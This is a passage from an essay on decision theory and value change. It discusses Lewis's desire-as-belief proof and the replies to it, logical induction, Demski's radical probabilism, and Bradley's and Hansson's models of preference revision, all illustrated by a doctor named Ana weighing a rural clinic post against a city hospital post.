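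1. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Writing a subscript for attitudes after learning A, Des_A(A) = Des(A). This premise is called Invariance.
2. The thesis still holds after Ana learns A, so Des_A(A) = P_A(A°).
3. Ana learns by conditioning, so P_A(A°) = P(A° | A).
4. Therefore P(A°) = P(A° | A). The propositions "Ana goes to the clinic" and "it is good that Ana goes to the clinic" must be probabilistically independent.

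A and A° may well be independent on Monday. But they must remain independent whatever Ana learns, and conditioning doesn't guarantee that. Suppose they are independent and she gives each a credence of 0.5. Then her old teacher, who knows her well and has seen a draft of the ministry's list, tells her that she will either go to the clinic or miss something good. She now knows that at least one of A and A° is true.

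| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes, and going is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ana goes, and going is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ana does not go, but going would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ana does not go, and going would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Each proposition now has credence 2/3. They are no longer independent, because their conjunction has credence 1/3 rather than 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. By the desire-as-belief thesis, the desirability of going is now 2/3. If Ana then learned that she was going, her credence that going is good would drop to 1/2. The thesis would then require the desirability of going to drop to 1/2 as well, but invariance requires it to stay at 2/3.

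The teacher's remark is contrived, but the proof needs only one possible piece of evidence that breaks the independence, and there are many. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use the information that A and A° are not both true. This would leave Ana with credence 1/3 that going is good, and credence 0 that it is good given that she goes. The gap can be this large in either direction, so requiring only that desires roughly match beliefs doesn't help, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) observe in *Desire Beyond Belief*. The thesis holds only in trivial cases, such as when an agent is already certain about the propositions in question.

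### Does learning that something is true change its desirability?

The weights in Jeffrey's averaging formula are probabilities given A. Learning A doesn't change them, so A's desirability can change only if the value of some completely specific possibility changes. Lewis argued that this can't happen, because a completely specific possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, and anyone valuing the possibility applies that hypothesis. For example, he said it would be good if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He gives this possibility a very low credence because of his real opinion of pain, but that opinion doesn't affect the value he gives it.

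Bradley and Stefánsson reject this argument. They say that for a possibility to settle everything about its own value, it would have to include a claim about how good it is. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without believing in such self-referring propositions.

They also argue that Invariance contradicts Jeffrey's theory as people usually interpret it. A tautology, such as "Ana goes to the clinic or she doesn't", is never news, so its desirability should stay constant, by convention at zero. Suppose Ana has credence 0.5 that she will go, and going has desirability 2 and not going −2. The average, weighted by her credences, is 0. A rumour then raises her credence to 0.9. If the average stays at 0 and the gap between the two desirabilities stays at 4, the desirability of going must fall to 0.4 and that of not going to −3.6. Once she is certain of going, its desirability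 is 0. This fits the way people respond to news. Someone almost sure of surviving the day isn't thrilled to hear that they will, but would be devastated to hear that they won't.

In this example, however, only the zero point has moved. If Ana instead kept the values 2 and −2 and let the tautology's desirability rise to 2 as she became certain of going, Invariance would hold. Jeffrey considered letting the tautology's desirability vary. Stefánsson, who had already argued against Invariance in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), acknowledges that Jeffrey and Joyce accept Invariance, or something that implies it, in their books.

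Fixing the tautology's desirability also means that everything Ana is certain of must have the same desirability. If the desire-as-belief thesis is true, she must then be equally confident that each of these things is good, whether it is a friend's recovery or a friend's death. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, and that her ranking of possible worlds from better to worse can stay the same. This answer is reasonable for desirabilities but harder to accept for credences, since people who learn that a friend has died don't become less sure that it is bad.

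Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis themselves, using a counterexample that doesn't depend on Invariance. Two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain, say 0.9, that it would be good if Ann were saved, and you find it about twice as desirable that both be saved. The thesis would require a credence of 1.8 that saving both is good, but credence can't exceed 1. Under the thesis, even a credence of 0.95 would make saving both only about 5 per cent more desirable than saving Ann alone. How much someone wants a thing depends on how good they think it is, as well as on how sure they are that it is good. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek consider a version of the thesis that uses causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what an act would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. The example defeats that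 version too.

### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List show that Invariance and the thesis can both hold if one restricts what the agent learns. They describe each possible world as a complete set of non-evaluative facts paired with a complete set of truths about value. The probability of the pair is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. They apply the thesis only to factual propositions and assume that "A is good" is purely a claim about value. A and A° are then independent, and remain so whenever the agent learns a purely factual proposition. If Ana's credence that the ministry will send her to the clinic rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her credence that going would be good does not change. The teacher's remark mixes fact and value, so the construction excludes it.

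This severely restricts a theory of moral learning, because no fact can then be evidence about value. Ana could watch patients recover at the clinic for a month without changing her mind about what is good. Her shame, which earlier served as evidence of what she valued, could not be evidence of what is worth valuing.

Bradley and List accept that facts and values may be correlated for some agents, and think Invariance is what becomes implausible in those cases. Their example is an athlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump. This athlete will prefer worlds in which the high jump counts for more in deciding who is a good athlete, but might prefer the opposite on learning that they are going to sprint well. The example is believable as an account of what athletes hope for, but Ana wants to find out what matters, and hoping that the answer will suit her doesn't help her find it.

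### Letting the meaning of "good" vary

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes A° is the same proposition for every agent and every state of mind. They suggest that "good" might instead be indexical, so that what it expresses depends on the speaker's attitudes, much as what "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is. In the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, for instance, "It is good that I'm going to the clinic" means that the speaker approves of going. As Ana's attitudes change, the sentence comes to express a different proposition. After the teacher's remark, the proposition it used to express has credence 2/3, but the one it now expresses may have credence 1/2. Lewis's proof no longer works, because it compares credences in a single proposition.

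Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any strength of desire, some proposition will have a matching credence, but the match doesn't make that proposition about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some ethical theories give a principled reason for the shift. If the right act is the one that produces the most good by the agent's own expectations, then what "right" refers to depends on the agent's credences.

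This view makes it hard to say what a change of mind is. If Ana denies on Monday that going to the clinic is good and affirms it on Sunday, she hasn't contradicted herself, because she has described two different attitudes. Lewis had raised the same difficulty for a similar theory of "if" sentences. Hájek and Pettit reply that people assume their minds work alike, so when their attitudes differ, they suspect that one of them has made a mistake. This may explain why people argue about what is good, but it gives Ana no rule for revising her values. She can use conditioning to update her confidence in a given proposition, but it doesn't determine which proposition "good" will express next.

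### Making the belief conditional

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changed the credence that desire has to match. His version of the thesis is

Des(A) = P(A° | A).

Ana's desire to go to the clinic now equals her credence that going is good on the supposition that she goes. This conditional credence was 1/2 before the teacher's remark, is still 1/2 after it, and would remain 1/2 if she learned that she was going. The thesis no longer conflicts with invariance and conditioning.

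Lewis replied that Price's formula amounts to Des(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reads Lewis as objecting that any two rational agents with the same initial credences and the same evidence would have to want the same things. People who believe in objective goods may accept that. Campbell suggests that everyone else can let G differ between agents.

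Campbell also argues that the original thesis, combined with Invariance and Jeffrey's averaging formula, already implies that the credence in A° equals the credence in a good outcome given A. If so, Lewis was wrong to treat A and A° as propositions that could vary separately. This may not help the thesis much, because Lewis had argued in earlier work on conditionals that, except in trivial cases, no fixed proposition has a credence that always equals a given conditional credence. Campbell admits that these earlier results would give Lewis another argument against the thesis, but notes that they are controversial.

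Price's formula causes another problem when Ana makes the choice herself. If she trusts her own judgement, her choosing either the clinic or the hospital is evidence that the one she chose is good. Her credence that an option is good, given that she chooses it, could be 0.9 for both, and her desires would then not help her choose.

### Learning how good something is

A conditional formula can also take account of degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person's desire for something should equal its expected goodness:

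Des(A) = Σ i · P(Gᵢ | A),

where Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this follows from Jeffrey's own formula once one sorts possible worlds by how good they are. Broome's proposal is neutral about what makes a world good. A follower of Hume can say that people's desires do, and an opponent can deny it.

Lewis's theorem rules out a permanent match between the desirability of A and the credence in one fixed proposition, "A is good", for an agent who satisfies Invariance and might learn anything. It still allows an agent to learn what is good and to want things accordingly. Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that a life at the clinic would be good to degree 4 or to degree 10, which gives the clinic a desirability of 7. She then gets evidence that is five times as likely if the correct figure is 10 as if it is 4. Her credence in 10 rises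 to 5/6, and the clinic's desirability rises to 5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 4 = 9. These are the values she gave the clinic earlier, 7 on Monday and 9 on Sunday.

If the value of each possible world stays fixed, Broome's formula and Invariance both still hold however often Ana conditions. Broome's thesis may face other obstacles. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that the thesis and three further conditions, which Nissan-Rozen presents as reasonable, can hold together only in trivial cases.

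The calculation has the same structure as learning an unknown utility function, but the likelihoods are even harder to justify. If Ana cares deeply about service, that would help explain why the thought of the hospital makes her ashamed. If the clinic really is better, it is much less clear how that could explain anything she feels. The evidence that raises her credence to 5/6 would also have to come from her own thinking.

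## How can thinking change values without new evidence?

Thinking can give Ana evidence only if she can learn something new from it. Standard probability theory rules this out. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), so an ideal Bayesian agent who is certain of A must also be certain of everything that follows from A, however long the derivation. Such an agent is called logically omniscient.

Ana is not like this. On Monday she has credence 0.9 that a doctor does more good where patients have fewer alternatives, and credence 0.9 that someone who could be content with either of two careers should take the one that does more good. She knows that either post would content her, and that the clinic's patients have fewer alternatives than the hospital's. Together, these principles and facts imply that the clinic is the better choice. But she has used the first principle only in arguments about health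 policy and the second only in advice to her younger brother, and has never considered them together. Her credence that the clinic is better is 0.3.

These credences violate the laws of probability. The probability that at least one principle is false is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so Ana should have a credence of at least 0.8 that both are true, and therefore at least 0.8 that the clinic is better. An ideal Bayesian agent could never have her Monday credences, so it could never discover on Thursday that they clash. Discoveries of this kind are a large part of what people call thinking things over.

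### Uncertainty about what follows

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because a coin toss we didn't see determined the input, and we can't work out how the coin landed by thinking. Or we might be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we could work out by thought alone but haven't. This second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from what one already accepts, is called logical uncertainty. But if that digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since anything implies a mathematical truth. By the law above, a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

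I. J. Good wrote about the problem in 1950, and Savage acknowledged it in 1967. That same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the conditions on rational credence so that an implication constrains people's credences only once they know it holds. The usual argument for the conditions appeals to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Hacking weakened this argument too, holding that a Dutch book shows people to be irrational only if they know enough logic to see the loss coming. By this standard, Ana's credences are not irrational on Monday, but when she puts her two principles together on Thursday, she has to change at least one of them.

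This seems right about Thursday but too lenient about Monday. Hacking's conditions allow someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π to be 99 per cent sure that it is a 7. Most people would say that the sensible credence is about 10 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals leave open how to assign probabilities before finding a proof, when a reasoner most needs them.

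### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats credences as prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner with credence 0.3 in a sentence on day n must buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents that day. Each day, a deductive process adds a few proven sentences to a list.

The reasoner faces traders, which are strategies for placing orders based on the date and the history of prices. The orders have to vary continuously with the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues impose this condition because of sentences such as "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". A trader would gain by buying this sentence below 50 cents and by selling it at 50 cents or more. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. The condition makes them switch gradually, so there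 is a price in between at which they do neither.

On a given day, a trader's holdings have a worth under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far. A trader exploits the market if these worths, across all days and labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

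Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only what it spends before the sentence appears on the list. After that, it makes a guaranteed 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

A trader can exploit Ana's credences with a subtler strategy. On Thursday, once the implication is on the list, it can sell her one share in each principle at 90 cents and buy a share in "the clinic is better" for 30 cents, which leaves it with $1.50. If both principles are true, it owes Ana $2, but its own share is worth $1. If at most one is true, it owes her at most $1. In every case the trader keeps at least 50 cents, and it can repeat the trade every day until she changes her prices. Before Thursday the trade was risky, because nobody had yet ruled out that both principles were true and the clinic was worse.

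Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm merges the traders into one composite trader, adding more each day, and then sets prices that the composite cannot exploit.

### What the criterion guarantees

Every price converges. If the price of some sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could make at least 20 cents on each swing by buying below 40 and selling above 60. The limiting prices are also coherent: theorems end at $1, refutable sentences end at $0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. The prices therefore approach logical omniscience over infinite time.

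A simpler method could achieve that much by pricing everything at 0 and correcting each price when a proof arrived. More impressively, if an efficient procedure generates a series of theorems, a logical inductor will eventually price each one close to $1 as soon as it appears, even if proving it takes vastly longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof. If no efficient method could find a pattern in which statements are true, the prices settle on how often they are true, such as 10 cents for "this distant digit of π is a 7".

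This gives Ana's hunches a legitimate role. Suppose she has often felt drawn to a conclusion and later worked out that it followed from principles she already held. If on Tuesday she feels drawn to the clinic, she has some reason to expect that her principles favour it, although she has not yet seen how. This is easier to defend than treating shame as a sign of a hidden utility function, because she can check how often she has found derivations for her hunches, including whether she has found one for this hunch by Thursday.

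However, these guarantees hold in the limit or after some finite time, and the theorems set no useful bound on how long that is, so little follows from them about a single week. The algorithm also wastes computing resources and has no way of deciding what to think about next. That second limitation is most of Ana's problem, since she had both principles all along but never brought them together. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

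### Revision without a rule

Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) draws out the consequences for belief revision. Radical probabilism is Richard Jeffrey's name for his own philosophy of belief, and Demski regards logical induction as one way of working it out in detail. He contrasts Jeffrey's philosophy with the view that all rational belief change is conditioning. That view assumes that only observations give an agent reason to change its credences, that the agent becomes certain of what it observes, and that its credences conditional on the observation stay the same (rigidity). Jeffrey dropped all three assumptions and required only that an agent's credences be coherent at each moment and that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against it.

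Dropping certainty alone changes little. In the earlier example, Ana's credence that service matters most to her was 0.63 if imagining the hospital made her ashamed and 0.10 if it didn't. Suppose she can't tell whether she felt shame or just nerves, and is 80 per cent sure that it was shame. Jeffrey's rule for such cases averages the two results:

0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.52.

This is still above 0.43, the level at which she prefers the clinic. She would need to be only about 62 per cent sure that she had felt shame.

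Dropping rigidity matters much more. When Ana remembered that everyone in her village felt ashamed of leaving, she changed her mind about what shame is evidence of. Her credence that service matters most, given shame, therefore fell from 0.63 to 0.36. Conditioning on the shame can't produce this change, because it holds that conditional credence fixed. Demski calls such changes fluid updates and attributes them mainly to having had longer to think.

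Demski points out that the well-known Dutch book argument for conditioning requires a bookmaker who knows in advance how the agent will revise its credences. The argument therefore shows only that if an agent has a settled plan for revising its credences, that plan should be rigid. Ana had no plan for how she would change after thinking about her village for an hour, so the argument does not apply to her.

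Demski concludes that no single change of mind is irrational, but that never settling down is. An agent that updates by conditioning can fail to settle. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time, when the coin is actually fair. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, returning the agent to even credences, and each time the next toss will move it to 2/3 for one hypothesis or the other. Ana could swing in the same way between "income matters most" and "service matters most" if she cared about both equally but had not considered that possibility. A reasoner that guarded against traders who profit from such swings would give less weight to each new feeling as the pattern repeated.

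### Values without a function over worlds

*Radical Probabilism* is about belief. Demski had made the corresponding proposal about values a few months earlier, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. There he argues against what he calls reductive utility, the view that an agent's preferences come from a function that computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. On that view, someone who cares about beauty needs a function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles.

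Demski prefers to start with the things an agent can think about. He uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which the desirabilities of propositions need not be averages over complete worlds. Ana can value "I work at the clinic" at 7, and "I work at the clinic and stay ten years" at 8, without assigning a value to any complete world. Demski doubts that people have utility functions even approximately, and finds it easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions".

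He illustrates the difference with a button. Pressing it on any day, however late, brings 10 units of utility, and never pressing it brings −10. To compute the utility of a whole history, a program would search the days for a press, and in a history without one it would search forever. So no program can compute this utility function, and reductive utility excludes the preference. An agent that assigns values to propositions can still have this preference. Suppose it starts with credence 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, its credence in "never" is 2/3 and its expected utility is about −3.3. After two such days, they are 0.8 and −6. At each step the agent has a coherent valuation without having to evaluate an infinite history.

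Demski then replaces the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms with logical induction. The agent may revise its expectations of value however it likes, as long as they aren't too easy to exploit. It has no underlying utility function, only a current estimate of an uncertain quantity. Ana can therefore raise her estimate of the clinic's value from 7 to 9 during her week without having misread a function that assigned it 9 all along. She also doesn't need the complete list of hypotheses about herself that the model of value uncertainty required.

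In a review published with the essay, the reviewer accepts Demski's complaint about physical descriptions but finds the case for his alternative weak. According to the reviewer, a full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and would include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski seems to expect logical induction to provide all this, but the reviewer says he hasn't shown that it does. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute. Ana doesn't need one, because her career will last finitely many days. The proposal does let her value the clinic without first valuing everything else.

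### What could correct a market on values?

Demski warns that if delay brings some benefit, an agent built on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will press it. This belief is false but coherent, and no proof ever refutes it. Demski leaves open what feedback would prevent the mistake.

In mathematics, the deductive process gives this kind of feedback by showing that some prices were wrong as well as inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes an application that also provides such feedback. A program playing a game against an unfamiliar program can price the sentence "my opponent will cooperate" before it has a proof either way, and the opponent's move then settles whether the sentence was true. There is no comparable event that would settle whether "the clinic is better" is true.

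Proofs can still establish that Ana's principles imply a conclusion. This is enough to show that her Monday prices can be exploited, because the definition of exploitation counts gains from inconsistent prices even on sentences that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two unprovable sentences whose disjunction ("one or the other is true") is a theorem. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader who buys one share of each pays 50 cents for a portfolio worth at least $1.

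But such a trader profits only from inconsistencies between prices. It can no longer profit from Ana once her credences in the two principles add up to no more than 1 plus her credence that the clinic is better. She can meet this condition in several ways.

| | Policy principle | Career principle | Clinic is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Accept the conclusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
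| Give up the advice to her brother | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Adjust all three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If a mistake in either direction would be equally bad for her, she chooses the clinic in the second and fourth rows and the hospital in the third. No trader can exploit any of these repairs, and more time to think won't necessarily narrow them to one. If the proofs leave a sentence undecided, the logical induction criterion requires its limiting price to be strictly between $0 and $1 but doesn't determine what that price is.

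Ana could try to add a source of correction by having shares in the clinic pay out if she is glad after a year that she went. This would settle whether she is glad, but whether her gladness shows that the clinic was better is a separate question about value, which has its own price and which nothing settles. The shares might instead pay out according to her judgement on Sunday. Her Monday prices would then forecast what she will think on Sunday, and they could be very accurate simply because she knew that the recruiter would flatter her all week. Logical inductors do come to trust their later prices over their present ones, but those later prices reflect more proofs and more computation. Ana has the same reason to defer to her Sunday self about what her principles imply. Her Sunday opinion about whether those principles are right is better only if something during the week improved it.

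*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also treats utilities as provisional hypotheses about one's values, open to "disciplined revision". A market disciplines revision only by penalising inconsistency. That is enough to move Ana from Monday's row of the table to one of the others, which explains how what she wants could change during a week without new facts. To choose between the other rows, she also needs a view about which of her attitudes she should revise.

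## When one preference changes, what happens to the rest?

Suppose Ana does settle where to start. Over the week she comes to care much more about patients who have no other doctor. Let S be the proposition "my work reaches people who would otherwise go without". S bears on both of her job offers, so her new concern for S ought to affect how she ranks them. Her attitudes on Monday are as follows.

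| | Desirability if S is true | Desirability if S is false | Probability of S | Desirability of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural clinic | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| City hospital | 9 | 7 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

The last column applies Jeffrey's averaging formula. The clinic gets 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 and the hospital gets 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4. On Monday, Ana already likes S by 2 units at either post, but she likes the hospital much more than the clinic. Learning more about S could not change her ranking, because the clinic is worth at most 4 to her and the hospital at least 7.

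### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Richard Bradley describes three rules for carrying a change through the rest of an agent's attitudes. Under classical conditioning, only the agent's information changes. Jeffrey conditioning also lets its prior beliefs change, and generalised conditioning lets its fundamental desires change as well.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, works out the mathematics. When an agent conditions on a proposition A in the classical way, its desirabilities change along with its credences. The new ones are its old conditional desirabilities given A, which he defines by

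Des(X | A) = Des(X and A) − Des(A) + Des(T),

where T is a tautology. This measures how welcome the news of X would be to someone who already took A for granted. One of his examples is a dinner guest who would rather bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Once a phone call has settled the menu, the guest should simply adopt the matching conditional preference.

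Bradley defends the definition with a money-pump argument that he admits is rough. Suppose someone would pay 10 for a picnic in sunshine, but only 3 for the sunshine and, once sure of that, 5 for the picnic. A dealer could sell them the pair for 10 and buy it back in two parts for 8. Other decision theorists, including Jeffrey and Joyce, equate the desirability of X given A with the desirability of "X and A". Both definitions rank options the same way once A is supposed, so we can't tell from an agent's preferences which is right. Bradley prefers his own because it separates attitudes that can change independently. Someone who decides to get fit may come to like the idea of a long walk to work without changing their mind about phoning their mother on the way. On the rival definition, the desirability of the phone call given the walk would have to change too.

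Jeffrey conditioning is the rule Ana used when she was only 80 per cent sure that she had felt shame. It needs a partition, which is a set of mutually exclusive propositions that together cover every possibility. Bradley extends the rule to desirabilities in two steps. The agent first values X by averaging the old desirabilities of the ways X could be true, weighted by their new probabilities. She then shifts the whole scale so that the tautology's desirability stays the same.

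A change of belief can affect a preference by changing what the agent expects from an option or how attractive a possible outcome is. Bradley illustrates the first with an invitation to lunch with a friend who serves either pizza, which he likes, or lasagne, which he can barely stomach. His wife reminds him that last time it was lasagne, which makes him certain of pizza, and he now wants to go. To illustrate the second, he imagines that he has hay fever and learns that the pollen count is low. This makes eating outside more attractive, though his friend is no more likely to set the table there. The reminder about the lasagne is closer to reflection than to observation, and Bradley explicitly allows deliberation to shift an agent's credences. But Jeffrey conditioning on S can't reverse Ana's ranking either, because it doesn't change how the four values in her table relate to one another.

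### Raising the value of one proposition

Generalised conditioning lets the desirabilities of the partition's members change along with their probabilities. If the members are A₁, A₂ and so on, then for any proposition X

P_new(X) = Σ P(X | Aᵢ) · P_new(Aᵢ)

Des_new(X) = Σ [Des(X and Aᵢ) + Des_new(Aᵢ) − Des(Aᵢ)] · P_new(Aᵢ | X).

The first equation is Jeffrey's rule for credences. The second takes each way X could be true, adjusts its old desirability by the change in the desirability of Aᵢ, and averages the results. Both equations assume rigidity, which here means that Des_new(X | Aᵢ) = Des(X | Aᵢ) for every X and every Aᵢ. Bradley proves that if conditional desirabilities are rigid, so are conditional credences. He also proves that if an agent satisfies the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, its desirabilities are unbounded, and its ranking of options on the supposition of each Aᵢ stays the same, then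 generalised conditioning describes its change of attitude.

Ana's credences don't change, so the second equation reduces to

Des_new(X) = Des(X) + Σ [Des_new(Aᵢ) − Des(Aᵢ)] · P(Aᵢ | X).

Her partition is S and not-S. Suppose the desirability of S rises by 10 and that of not-S stays the same. Then

clinic: 3.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.8

hospital: 7.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.4.

She now prefers the clinic. Any rise above about 5.1 would have been enough.

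Strictly speaking, Bradley also keeps the desirability of the tautology fixed, so S can't become more desirable unless not-S becomes less so. If Ana thinks she is equally likely to end up at either post, her credence in S is 0.55. A gap of 10 then requires S to rise by 4.5 and not-S to fall by 5.5, which puts the clinic at 7.3 and the hospital at 3.9. All the numbers are 5.5 lower than before, but the clinic still leads by 3.4.

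Under rigidity, Ana's preferences on the supposition that S is true, and on the supposition that it is false, stay fixed when her values change. She still prefers the hospital to the clinic by 5 units whether she supposes that S is true (19 to 14) or false (7 to 2). She prefers the clinic overall only because S is so much more likely there, not because she has become fonder of country life.

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of S measures how welcome the news of S would be. With equal chances of the two posts, S has a desirability of about 4.9 on Monday and not-S about 6.4. Ana wanted to reach such patients, but news that she would be reaching them would have disappointed her because it would have meant that she was probably going to the clinic. If she had grown fonder of the countryside, S would have become more desirable too, for the same reason. So the new desirability of S doesn't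 by itself show that Ana cares more about these patients. The modeller also has to know that her preferences given S, and given not-S, have stayed the same.

Ana's conditional credences may not have stayed fixed. A doctor who cares a great deal about people without medical care can find them in a city. Suppose Ana realises that if she took the hospital post, she would now volunteer for its street medicine team, and so raises her credence in S, that she reaches such people, given the hospital from 0.2 to 0.7. The hospital is then worth 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 7 = 15.4, and she should stay in the city. This breaks rigidity, because her credence that she is at the hospital given S has gone up. Under generalised conditioning on S and not-S, she would have chosen the clinic.

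Bradley doesn't claim that rigidity always holds. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley (2005) argued that a change in belief can itself give someone grounds for changing their conditional beliefs, and concluded that the methods of conditioning are tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference. This is a large concession for a theory of reflection, because some change in Ana's values might well give her reason to rethink what each post would be like, and she can't use the equations to work out when it does.

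Choosing the partition also takes judgement. For any two states of mind that satisfy Jeffrey's axioms, generalised conditioning on some partition leads from one to the other. If Ana used the four cells of her table as the partition, she could reach any new set of values. The model limits her new values only after someone has decided that the change was in S and nothing finer. But this flexibility also makes changes reversible. If Ana decides next month that she had exaggerated the importance of S, lowering it by 10 will restore her Monday attitudes exactly.

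### Hansson's logic of preference revision

People often know less about their change of mind than these equations require. Ana might know only that she now prefers the clinic to the hospital. If she uses the posts as the partition, Bradley's equation returns the desirabilities she put in, so she still has to decide how her new preference affects her other options.

Sven Ove Hansson developed a logic for this problem in the 1990s. He modelled it on AGM, a theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Suppose someone believes that Jo works at the clinic and that everyone there is over fifty, and then learns that Jo is thirty. To stay consistent, they must give up one of the two beliefs. AGM describes how to take in the new information while losing as little as possible of the old.

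Hansson's version replaces beliefs with preference sentences such as "the hospital is better than the clinic". He represents an agent's state of mind by a set of rankings, and the agent holds a preference only if it appears in every ranking in the set. Ana can therefore be sure that either the hospital or the university post is better than the clinic without having decided which.

He distinguishes four kinds of change. In a revision, the agent acquires a preference, as when Ana comes to prefer the clinic to the hospital. In a contraction, the agent drops a preference without adopting the opposite one. Ana might stop preferring the hospital and have no view for a while. The other two kinds change the list of options. An addition occurs if Ana starts to consider a post on a hospital ship, and a subtraction occurs if the university withdraws its offer.

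The rule for revision is to choose the consistent result most similar to the old state of mind. A simple way to measure similarity is to count how many preferences between pairs of options have changed. Suppose Ana ranked the hospital first, the university post second and the clinic third, and now prefers the clinic to the hospital. She can't make only this change, because her preferences would then run in a circle. Three strict rankings fit her new preference.

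| New ranking, best first | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
| University, clinic, hospital | 2 |
| Clinic, hospital, university | 2 |
| Clinic, university, hospital | 3 |

Minimal change rules out the last ranking but leaves the other two tied. The tie affects Ana's decision, because she accepts the clinic post under one ranking and goes to the university under the other.

Hansson handles such cases by adding a priority index, which marks the options that should move first. The agent finds the results that change the fewest comparisons among the unmarked options, then chooses from these by counting changes across all the comparisons. If Ana marks the clinic, she keeps her preference for the hospital over the university post, and the clinic moves to the top. If she marks the hospital, she keeps her preference for the university post over the clinic, and the hospital drops to the bottom. This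 breaks the tie correctly if she knows whether she now likes the clinic more or the hospital less, but she can't get that information from the ranking or the logic.

### Counting changes

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Hansson's approach with Bradley's on three test cases. He assumes that people should keep a preference that is consistent with their others unless they have a reason to give it up. He gives three reasons for this conservatism. Forming new preferences and living up to them takes effort. Old preferences reflect past reasoning that the person may have forgotten. And people need some stability in what they want in order to make long-term plans and remain recognisably themselves.

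These are good reasons not to change one's mind carelessly, but reflection is partly a way of checking the results of earlier reasoning. When Ana remembered that everyone in her village felt ashamed of leaving, she found that one of her attitudes might rest on very little reasoning. Conservatism would then protect a preference only until she examined it.

Bradley's model contains no measure of similarity, so Grüne-Yanoff tries two. One counts the options that receive a new desirability. The other, which Bradley suggested to him, puts the old and new desirabilities on a comparable scale and adds up the differences between them.

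His first case has the same structure as Ana's, with three restaurants in place of three posts. Someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Counting comparisons and counting options both rule out reversing the whole ranking, but adding up distances does not. If the restaurants are one step apart, moving the top one to the bottom shifts it by two steps and each of the others by one, for a total of four. Reversing the ranking shifts the top and bottom restaurants by two steps each, which is also four. Grüne-Yanoff counts this tie against the measure, though it depends on his simplifying assumption that the restaurants are equally spaced.

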